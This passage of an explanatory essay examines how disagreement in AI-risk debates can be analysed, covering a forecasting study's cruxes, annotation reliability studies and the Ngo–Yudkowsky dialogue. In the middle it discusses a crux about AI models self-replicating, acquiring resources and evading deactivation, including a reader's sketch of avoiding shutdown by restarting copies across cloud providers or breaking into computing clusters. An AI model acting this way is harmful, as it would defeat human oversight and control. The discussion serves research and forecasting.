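If C happens, the sceptic's estimate rises about sevenfold, but the concerned person's rises by ten percentage points, so the gap between them widens to 0.28. If C doesn't happen, both estimates fall and the gap narrows to about 0.10. C is therefore a crux for both of them to some degree, but the sceptic's estimate stays far below the concerned person's either way.

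The expected change in the gap depends on how likely C is, which they also disagree about. If they gave C the same probability, learning whether C is true could widen or narrow the gap, but the average gap afterward would be the same as it is now. This holds whenever the same person has the higher estimate whether or not C is true. For two such people, a good crux therefore has to be something to which they assign different probabilities. Events that both consider unlikely, however alarming, can't be expected to bring them much closer.

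### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after its earlier forecasting tournament had left specialists and superforecasters far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Their longer account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes the procedure and results in detail.

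The study had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

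Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also joined a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, each lasting an hour. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

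Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked participants for forecasts that took about ten minutes each. They developed four questions further and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. Nearly all the questions concerned events by 2030.

For each question, participants gave P(C) and P(X|C). The organisers worked out P(X|not C) by rearranging the formula:

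P(X|not C) = (P(X) − P(C)P(X|C)) / (1 − P(C))

This spares participants a difficult question, but if their other three numbers are inconsistent, the fourth will be misleading. For example, if someone puts P(X) at 0.10, P(C) at 0.5 and P(X|C) at 0.30, the implied probability of catastrophe without C is negative. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts, 2 per cent of the total, because they were incoherent.

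### Scoring the questions

The study scored each question in two ways. "Value of information" is how much one person can expect to learn about X from the answer to C. "Value of discrimination" is how much two people can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement, and it is negative if they can expect to disagree more.

The organisers calculated both on a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent may matter more than one from 15 to 18. Their worked examples for the value of information fit the standard formula for the expected reduction in uncertainty:

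value of information = H(P(X)) − P(C)H(P(X|C)) − P(not C)H(P(X|not C))

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H is zero when someone is certain and greatest when they think the chances are even. The most informative question possible would reveal whether X will happen, which would remove all the uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore report each score as a percentage of that maximum. In the invented example, C has about 6.5 per cent of the maximum value for the concerned person and about 15 per cent for the sceptic. The sceptic is less uncertain to begin with, so a small change in his estimate removes a larger share of his uncertainty.

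The real questions mostly did worse. The table gives each group's median answers, as percentages, to some of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 |
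| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 per cent or more | 30 | 5 | 28 | 1 |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5 | 2 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| The US economy grows by at least 4 per cent a year on average from 2023 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 0.1 |

Because the medians in a row can come from different people, they don't have to satisfy the formula.

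Among questions ending in 2030, each group's most informative one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result wouldn't affect their forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, new evidence would be the reason, and weren't planning just to follow the crowd. That is a sensible way to forecast, but such a question makes a poor crux because it doesn't identify the evidence.

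Apart from that, the two groups shared none of their five most informative questions. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment, dangerous capabilities and war. The sceptics would learn more from questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems that interfere in elections or seek power. The median member of each group would learn nothing from six of the questions, including the one about US growth and one about whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release. People often argue about both topics in public, so a topic can take up much of a debate without being a crux for either side.

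### The best shared crux

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This question, in its quick or longer version, was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven pairs.

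The study illustrates the effect with the example of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who is concerned. Blake puts the risk at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, Blake would move to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Blake would move to 0.196 per cent and Yael to 19.4 per cent, narrowing it to about 19 points.

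Blake puts the chance of a yes at 15 per cent and Yael puts it at 31.5 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into a single probability of about 22 per cent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. They report that the expected gap is then 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 per cent. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6 per cent. Their reduction is slightly larger, probably because they measured it on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the percentage points. Either way, we should expect the best short-term crux to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

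The invented pair does better with the same method. Their combined probability of C is 25 per cent, so they can expect the gap to fall from about 0.20 to 0.14. They disagree more than Blake and Yael do about whether C will happen, and C would change the concerned person's estimate more.

Most of the narrowing expected from this shared crux comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried after a positive finding, but gives that only a 1 per cent chance.

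Answering some questions would widen the disagreement between the camps. The question of whether the five alignment researchers become less worried would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10 per cent. In that pair, Riley puts the risk at 30 per cent, and would lower it to 15 if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire puts it at 0.0000001 per cent and wouldn't change her estimate in either case. Both expect the researchers not to change their minds, so the more likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire doesn't change her estimate.

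### Four explanations for the disagreement

The participants barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to take notice. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the groups still disagreed so much.

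One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the camps had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group listed all of these as the sceptics' arguments. The concerned group's own arguments included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial or political pressure to be careless, and the sceptics reported these too. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence against the explanation.

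Each group's account of the other's arguments left something out. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments had no entry for two points on the sceptics' own list, their doubts that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people and their view that 2100 is too soon for AI to be so dangerous. Some concerned participants did touch on these points in individual comments. These two omissions matter because the study later identifies dangerous goals and timing as two main sources of the disagreement.

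The organisers themselves judged how similar the lists were, and they didn't ask participants during the project whether they felt understood. Some participants said in comments that the other side had misunderstood them. Misattributed positions were probably not the main reason for the gap, but the study can't rule them out.

The camps' different expectations for events by 2030, shown in the table, are another possible explanation, but learning the answer to any one question would leave most of their disagreement about 2100 in place. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that their estimate will later rise above 1 per cent. The study also scored the questions one at a time, so it doesn't show how several surprising events together would affect the disagreement.

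The evidence gave more support to the explanation that the camps differed about the longer term. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks might still need people, that AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

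The camps' forecasts were closer for a wider set of bad outcomes, which also included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent.

| Period | Concerned: chance of a bad outcome | Sceptics: chance of a bad outcome |
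|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the two groups' similar totals overstate their agreement, because they combine different outcomes. The sceptics' median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02 per cent, while the other group's was 12 per cent.

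The camps also disagreed about what some long-term developments would mean. The organisers asked how a year of world economic growth above 15 per cent by 2070 would change participants' estimates of the risk. Ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Two people could therefore agree on how likely the growth is and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

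The last explanation is that the camps have different worldviews, which affect more than their opinions about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that predictions with many steps usually fail. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected something similar if a more intelligent agent appeared. One concerned participant described the contrast as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic lists everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a small chance of extinction. A concerned person lists everything that must go right for humanity to survive, multiplies those probabilities, and gets a small chance of survival.

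This fits the participants' comments well, but the study didn't measure worldviews. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that we can't call trust in long theoretical arguments a general difference until we know whether the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects. If it doesn't, trusting them about AI might be special pleading. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, so the preference for theory may result from the position rather than cause it. Studying the same people in an unrelated dispute could help decide between these possibilities.

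AI risk may be an unusually difficult subject on which to change minds through adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, about 34 per cent reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those are the scholars' own accounts, whereas the AI study recorded forecasts before and after the collaboration.

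### Objections to how the questions were worded

The central question counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over a large, comfortable but powerless population would not count, although many people would call it an existential catastrophe. One reader found the emphasis on extinction confusing. This reader thought extremely bad outcomes were about as likely as the concerned group did, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely. The wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because the medians were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent on whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

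The same reader asked what it means for AI to "displace" humans as the main force in the world. The word might cover cases in which people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. If the two camps had different cases in mind, some of the 405 years between their dates may come from using the word differently.

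Even the best shared crux is ambiguous. A reader pointed out that an AI could "avoid being deactivated" by renting space from several cloud companies and restarting a copy whenever someone shut one down, or by breaking into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. James, a sceptic in the study, similarly said that all three abilities might exist only in a very weak form.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may imagine different events when they answer such questions. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the criteria for a "yes". They would then be estimating P(X|C) for different versions of C, and part of the measured disagreement would be about what the question means. Before scoring a crux, a researcher could ask each person to describe a typical case in which the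 answer is yes.

The phrase "if this happens" is ambiguous too. New AI regulation could make people safer, but its passage could also be a sign that something frightening had already happened. Most participants seem to have taken such signs into account, so their answers don't show whether they think the regulation itself would help.

The numbers also call for caution because nobody has shown that people can forecast this far ahead, and with so few participants, the ranking of many questions could be due to chance. One question concerned two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 per cent if this happened. When the organisers asked again and allowed about an hour, the figure was 17 per cent, lower than the group's original estimate.

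People may also misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts substantially when politicians began to pay attention to AI. A measured crux is more precise than one a speaker names, but it depends just as much on how well the speaker knows what would change their mind.

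### The short-term cruxes at the end of 2026

Because nearly all the short-term questions run until 2030, the study's main test is still to come. A question about whether something will happen can be answered yes early, but it can't be answered no until the deadline. For the METR question, a no is expected to narrow the gap most, and that can't come before the end of 2030. A yes requires evaluators to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities, so an incident in which an AI agent exceeds its limits would not be enough.

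The sceptics' two most informative questions both depend on what superforecasters predict in 2030, so nothing that happens in 2026 can settle them. The question about US growth also covers the whole period. The question about alignment researchers could resolve as yes early if three of the five announced that they had halved their estimates.

The short-term outcomes will show which camp forecast them better, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust that camp's forecast for 2100. A sceptic could be right about slow progress until 2030 but still be wrong about what happens once AI exceeds human abilities.

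### Help from language models

Moderators and participants did a lot of work to find 250 possible cruxes and turn the best ones into questions. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models for some of this kind of work. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, took part in both projects.

The dispute was between two camps of researchers over whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewers' own community. Language models extracted and organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the designs, preregistered their plans and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People did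 overestimate the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare their AI-assisted collaboration with one without AI, so the models may have contributed little to the convergence. The experiments probably contributed more, since they gave both camps new evidence on the exact point in dispute. Language models could save time in an AI risk debate by proposing cruxes, and each speaker could then say whether resolving them would change their mind. But no experiment can yet show whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the questions people can answer sooner seem to settle only a small part of the disagreement.

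## How reliably the methods tell the cases apart

An analyst who proposes a crux can ask the speaker whether it really is one. Other labels need checking too. If an analyst claims that Ben misattributed a view to Ana, there are three separate things to test:

1. Would other analysts, working on their own, give the exchange the same label?
2. Would Ana and Ben accept the analyst's account of what each of them meant?
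3. If someone cleared up the alleged misunderstanding, would the dispute change?

A label that passes the first test can still fail the others. Suppose two analysts agree that Ben took Ana to be talking about today's chatbots. Ben may tell them that he knew she meant future systems and doesn't expect those to plan either. The label then passes the first test but fails the second. Or Ben may admit that he misunderstood her, but still say, after she explains, that the systems of the 2040s won't be able to plan either. The label was then right, but the misunderstanding wasn't the reason they disagreed.

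The later tests also have weaknesses. A speaker may reject an accurate reconstruction because it makes his argument look bad. A dispute may fade after a clarification just because one side has grown tired of arguing.

### Inference Anchoring Theory

Most of the published figures concern the first test. Many of those for recorded debates come from researchers who use Inference Anchoring Theory, a method that ties each inference to the move in the conversation that produced it. *Recognising Argumentation In Dialogical Context* (2014) gives an example. Bob says we should increase funding for science, Alice asks why, and Bob answers that science is necessary for successful industry. His answer is a reason for more funding only because it responds to Alice's question, since it doesn't mention funding or contain the word "because". The analyst therefore attaches the inference to the step from her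 question to his answer.

The full analysis has two columns. The first lists what people said, in order, and the second lists the claims they expressed, rewritten so that each makes sense on its own. Links between the columns record what the speaker was doing, such as asserting, asking or disagreeing. Claims can also be linked to each other when one supports, conflicts with or rephrases another. An answer counts as a rephrasing of the question because it fills in what the question left open.

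*QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the BBC's *Question Time*, in which a studio audience questions a panel of politicians and other public figures. In one episode, someone asked whether the pledges at a climate conference were a glimmer of hope or just more "blah blah blah" without Russia, India and China. Paul Polman, a panel member, called the question pertinent, which the analysis records as a rephrasing of the question. He then said that those countries had to be on board, which is recorded as support for his first remark. Finally, he said that the situation was a little better than the question suggested, which is recorded as a conflict with the question's gloomy message. A single label for the whole reply would omit either the agreement or the disagreement.

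Because every link needs a turn that created it, the analyst can't add an argument that nobody made. But the same rule keeps the method from connecting LeCun's and Yampolskiy's claims about control, since the two never replied to each other. A conflict link also shows only that a speaker presented two claims as incompatible. If Carla says that AI is an existential threat and David says it isn't, the analyst will record a conflict even if they disagree only about what the words mean, so someone still has to apply the joint-tenability test.

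### What analysts disagree about

The QT30 collection covers 30 episodes from 2020 and 2021, about 280,000 words. The analysts were 38 students, chosen from more than 60 who had taken a 15-hour course. A second student separately analyzed four random excerpts from each episode. Agreement between the two analyses was 0.56 on the CASS scale, which combines agreement on how to divide up the text, how the claims are connected and what the speakers were doing.

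US2016, an earlier collection of American presidential election debates and social media reactions to them, scored 0.752. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues point out that their own score covers all 38 students, whose experience varied a lot. The gap may therefore reflect the analysts more than the debates. A combined score can also be high even when the score for one component is low.

In *Disagreement space in argument analysis*, Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed (2022) examined 67 excerpts that two students had analysed. A senior analyst sorted 1,402 differences between the students' analyses into three kinds: errors, which break the written guidelines; fuzzy cases, where vague language allows slightly different readings; and ambiguous cases, where the language allows two quite distinct readings.

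| What the difference concerned | Errors | Fuzzy | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How claims are related | 355 | 47 | 146 | 548 |
| What the speaker's words refer to, and how to write them out | 258 | 176 | 14 | 448 |
| Which phrases belong to the claim | 130 | 40 | – | 170 |
| Where one claim ends and the next begins | 118 | – | 47 | 165 |
| Grammar | 46 | – | – | 46 |
| Gaps in the transcript | – | 25 | – | 25 |
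| Total | 907 | 288 | 207 | 1,402 |

The first two rows account for 71 per cent of the differences. They also matter most for finding where people talk past each other, because an analyst has to know what someone claimed and which earlier claim they meant to answer.

Some of the differences look small. Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, ended a comment about Covid cases and hospital admissions with "So creeping up." One student wrote that deaths were creeping up and the other wrote that cases were, and the senior analyst accepted both readings. Another speaker said "It is deep hypocrisy" about letting footballers and VIPs into the country without quarantine during a lockdown. One student turned this into the claim that the politician Robert Buckland was hypocritical. That was an error, and an analyst looking for misattributions can introduce one in this way.

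Students also often marked a response as an answer when it didn't answer the question, which is worrying for anyone who wants to detect non-responsive replies. Across the whole collection, the analysts linked only 899 of 2,353 questions (38 per cent) to an answer. It would be a mistake to count the other 62 per cent as evasions, because the total includes 215 rhetorical questions and many others that mainly made a point.

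About two-thirds of the differences were errors, so better training should help. The other third would remain even if every student followed the guidelines perfectly. The exact split is uncertain because only one person sorted the differences, and Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed don't report whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

The guidelines would need a change before anyone used them on AI risk debates. They require analysts to drop phrases such as "I think" unless the speaker's degree of belief is the point at issue, which it usually is in an argument about a 1 or 10 per cent chance of extinction.

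Explicit conflicts between speakers were rare. The analysts recorded 976 conflicts in almost 20,000 utterances, but in 636 of them a speaker was objecting to something in their own earlier words, for instance by reporting an official policy and then calling it absurd. Only 340 were between different people. Much of the disagreement on such a programme must therefore be implicit, and the analyst has to infer it.

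Annotators disagree about written arguments too. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), they reached a kappa of 0.83 on which passages were premises, but only 0.64 on which were claims and 0.62 on whether a claim was for or against the essay's position. They thus agreed more on which passages gave reasons than on what those reasons supported.

### Agreement that means less than it seems

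Researchers can raise agreement by improving the analysis, but also by making the task easier or by giving everyone the same starting point.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) shows how much agreement between annotators depends on their instructions. Three annotators searched political texts for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Their agreement started at an alpha of 0.018, which is practically chance, and reached 0.454 by the third set of texts. (Alpha resembles kappa but works for more than two people.) The first improvement came when the researchers made them write out the premises and conclusion of each argument. The second, larger improvement came after a new rule limited the task to controversial content. Writing out premises probably did improve the analysis, because it forces people to show their reasoning, but narrowing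 the task may just have removed the cases on which they disagreed.

A shared draft can have a similar effect. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes a 1993 study in which people labelled the grammatical roles of words. They agreed more when they corrected a program's output than when they started from scratch. A likely reason is anchoring, the tendency of people, including experts, to keep their judgements close to whatever starting point they are given. The study didn't involve debates, but two analysts who correct the same reconstruction of a debate by a language model would probably also agree more, and some of their agreement would be on the model's mistakes. They should at least begin from separate drafts.

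### Yudkowsky corrects a summary

The second test requires speakers who comment on accounts of their own views. Yudkowsky did this in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that began in September 2021. Yudkowsky thought that aligning powerful AI was extremely difficult. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to help with alignment research before they became dangerous. After the first session, Ngo summarised both sides in a shared document. The published conversation includes Yudkowsky's comments on that summary and a later attempt by Ngo to predict one of Yudkowsky's answers.

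| What Ngo ascribed to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's response | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques "will not be good enough" | They are not on course to be good enough, but failure isn't inevitable | A missing condition |
| Solving intellectual problems is deeply connected to taking over the world | So is chipping stone axes, if a system learns it in a general enough way, and people might be able to avert this default | Too narrow, and again a missing condition |
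| A planning system trained on human feedback may learn to make plans that people rate highly instead of good plans | Even a system that produced exactly the plans people asked for would be dangerous | A different argument from the one he gave |

The first correction took two attempts. Ngo changed the phrase to "will be very far from adequate", but Yudkowsky objected that "will" still made it an unconditional prediction. Ngo then suggested adding "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted. The claim that people may yet change course contradicts the version without those words, but Yudkowsky could agree with it and still hold the final version.

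Two careful analysts might easily have agreed on the wording that Yudkowsky rejected, because he had told Ngo "we all die", which sounds unconditional. But he had also mentioned unlikely cases in which people survive. His correction may have removed a misreading or made his own earlier statement more precise. Either way, it shows what he was willing to defend when he made it.

When Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he roughly endorsed the summary, Yudkowsky said only that he had commented on some of the phrasing. An analyst can record the corrected sentence as accepted, but shouldn't count his silence about the other sentences as approval.

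The problem in the third row is subtler, because Ngo predicted a reasonable argument, which Yudkowsky even restated in his own terms before giving a different argument. Someone who knows an opponent's views well enough to construct an argument he might make can still fail to predict which one he would choose. This is a good reason for an analyst who has only a recording to be careful about filling gaps in an argument.

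Yudkowsky later asked readers not to describe anything in the conversation as his "main" idea or "key" point. He said his arguments vary with what the other person doubts. The time Yudkowsky spends on a point may therefore reflect Ngo's doubts more than the structure of Yudkowsky's own case. He preferred "Eliezer replied that", which reports what a reader can observe, to "Eliezer's main reply", which involves guessing what he thinks. The Alignment Newsletter (2022) comes fairly close to this practice when it introduces Shah's summary as Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue".

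When he reread the early part of the conversation, he also noticed that he looked evasive. He had been pursuing his own prior guesses about where the two of them would get stuck, while Ngo was asking questions. He thought he had answered many of those questions later. Two analysts could mark the early replies non-responsive and be right about those turns, but they would be wrong to conclude that he had no answer.

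Ngo spent much of the debate asking Yudkowsky about his views, so he set out more of his own beliefs afterwards in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Anyone reconstructing Ngo's position from his questions alone would have had to guess at much of it.

The correction about the "current trajectory" doesn't seem to have changed the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky. They still disagreed about whether an AI system could do brilliant research without becoming dangerous, and they returned to the question in the next session. A later clarification had more effect. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be "non-consequentialist", and Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is by nature a route to some outcome. Ngo then distinguished a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations from one that pursues goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that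 the first was a coherent idea and might be somewhat less dangerous. They could then argue about how much safer it would be, and Ngo said he thought they were getting closer to the same page.

That is some evidence that the clarification passed the third test, but neither man gave a probability before and after it. They had also agreed to a long, friendly, moderated conversation in writing, which gave them an unusually good chance to resolve misunderstandings.

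### Hidden disagreement in meetings

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which people seem to agree but don't, which Naess would have called pseudo-agreement. ("Alignment" here means agreement between people, not the goals of AI systems.) In the paper's example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer says yes. The lead means an old version that a client uses, but the engineer spends the week studying its modern successor, PyTorch.

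The transcript of such a conversation contains no sign of disagreement, and the participants can't report one they don't know about. So Liu and colleagues had language models read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant then answered separately. In the Torch case, a question about which codebase to study would be enough. Different answers may indicate a hidden disagreement, and comparing them doesn't require a model to judge whether two differently worded statements conflict.

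Scoring a detector requires knowing which disagreements are there to be found. Liu and colleagues therefore planted them:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, invented two colleagues and gave each a public role, private aims and some unspoken assumptions. It also listed the points on which they differed, at least one of which concerned the meaning of a shared term.
2. The model wrote a conversation between them that never openly debated those points.
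3. It scored the result at both stages. A failure got one more attempt, and if that failed too, the conversation was thrown away.
4. The detector received only the transcript and the public roles, and wrote its questions.
5. Another model played each colleague, with access to that person's private aims and assumptions, and answered the questions.
6. A further check removed questions whose answers differed only because of their wording, along with duplicates and questions about something the colleagues had already discussed openly. It then matched the rest to the planted list.

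The test set contained 300 conversations. When the researchers simply asked nine models to list the hidden disagreements, the best reached an F1 of 33.8 per cent. The best model with the question method, GPT-5.4, reached 49.5 per cent. Its precision was 44.7 per cent, so more than half of the questions that counted towards its score did not expose a planted disagreement. Its recall was 57.7 per cent, so it missed about two-fifths of the disagreements. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached an F1 of 51.8 per cent, which was not significantly better.

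When the detector could also see the colleagues' private aims and assumptions, GPT-5.4 scored 82.0 and even a small untrained model scored 75.8. This is the most important result for anyone working from recordings, because much of the difficulty lay in what the transcript left out, though more capable models may get more out of a transcript. Ambiguous words were only part of the difficulty, since disagreements over definitions made up 24.2 per cent of the planted disagreements.

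Detectors may do better or worse with real colleagues than with invented ones, so the researchers also tested three detectors on 18 real meetings with 43 participants. The participants answered the questions without knowing which detector had written them, then judged whether each difference in their answers was a real disagreement they hadn't already discussed. The specially trained model found an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, against 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Participants accepted 94.5 per cent of the differences the trained model exposed.

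This is a good result on the second test, because the people concerned confirmed it. But it doesn't show how many disagreements the detectors missed. The trained model found 52.9 per cent of the disagreements that at least one of the three detectors found, and that figure excludes any that all three missed. A multiple-choice question can also create a difference by making people choose between options they had never considered. Participants could reject such questions, but someone who has just picked an answer may feel she held that view all along.

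The nearest thing to the third test was an experiment in which teams of AI agents had to solve problems together. On one set of problems, ordinary discussion led to a correct answer 24.6 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 35.4 per cent when questions from the trained detector exposed the agents' differences and they discussed the problem again. Questions from a weaker detector prompted about as much extra discussion but raised the rate to only 27.7 per cent, so it mattered what the agents discussed. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparable measure of what happened afterwards in the human meetings.

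### From meetings to public debates

An observer of an AI risk debate usually has the reverse problem, because the speakers appear to disagree but may agree or be discussing different things. The same kind of question might still help. Carla and David could each choose a range for the chance of catastrophe without using the word "threat". If they chose the same range, their quarrel over the sentence would seem to be about what "threat" means. This use of the method seems promising, but the study didn't test it.

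Colleagues also have a reason to answer honestly, because they want the project to succeed, but debaters are trying to persuade an audience. At the Munk debate, a sceptic who picked "between 0.1 and 1 per cent" would have given Tegmark his closing argument. Debaters would be under less pressure to avoid such an answer if the organisers kept the answers private until after the vote.

If the speakers aren't available, an analyst could use a language model to simulate their answers, but these would be guesses. Liu and colleagues warn that the private aims their detector infers are "model conjectures rather than verified beliefs", and advise against analysing people without their knowledge.

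Public figures leave a longer record than people in a private meeting. The interviews before the Munk debate contained assumptions about incentives that barely came up on stage. The large gain from private context suggests that interviews should help a detector too, although they contain only what a speaker was willing to say in public.

### What an error rate would mean

None of these studies measured how reliably a method tells real disagreements, non-responsive replies and misattributions apart in transcripts of AI risk debates. An invented example can at least show what such a method should be able to do.

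Suppose that 20 out of 100 clashes involve a misattribution, and that a method catches 70 per cent of these and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No misattribution | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The method flags 26 clashes and is right about 14 of them, or 54 per cent. Anyone who published the full list would falsely accuse 12 speakers of misrepresenting someone. The method gives the right answer in 82 of the 100 cases, but a method that never flagged anything would be right in 80.

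The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common misattributions are. If five of the 100 clashes involved one, about a fifth of the flags would be right. If 50 did, 82 per cent would be. A method that works well on exchanges where someone has already complained of being misrepresented may therefore work badly on a whole debate.

A second analyst helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that both have the error rates above, make their mistakes independently, and accuse someone only when both flag the clash. They would then expect to flag about 12 clashes, about 10 of them correctly, and to miss about half of the misattributions. But if they share the same assumptions, the second analyst may flag the same 26 clashes as the first, including the 12 that were flagged wrongly.

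Asking the speakers could remove many of those 12, and the third test might shorten the list further. If clearing up the misattribution changed the dispute in only half of the 14 genuine cases, 7 of the original 26 flags would mark a misunderstanding that affected the argument.

### The analyst's own side

Analysts could easily share the assumption that their own camp is right. Someone who fears a catastrophe knows many versions of the case for it, so a sceptic's crude summary of that case is likely to strike her as unfair, but she may not notice an equally crude summary of the sceptics' views. When a speaker on her side leaves out a premise, she can fill it in herself, whereas a gap in an opponent's argument looks to her like a mistake. She might also choose to examine the debates that her side found most frustrating. She can make all these errors in good faith, and sceptics can make them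 too.

Blinding would remove some of the cues. The analyst could receive a statement and a summary of it, without names, and judge whether the summary is accurate. Some summaries should be accurate ones written by allies or the speakers themselves, so that she can't assume every summary is an attack. The set could include both Ngo's first wording and the corrected one. Blinding can't hide everything, because a passage about paperclips and extinction immediately reveals its camp. Someone could rewrite the exchange as a dispute about bridges or vaccines, but they would have to preserve its logic exactly, and a biased rewriter could easily fail to do so.

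Pairing analysts from opposite camps wouldn't make either of them neutral, but it would make a bias visible. Suppose that a concerned analyst and a sceptical one each examine 80 summaries of an opponent's view, 40 by each camp:

| | Flags among summaries by sceptics | Flags among summaries by concerned people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
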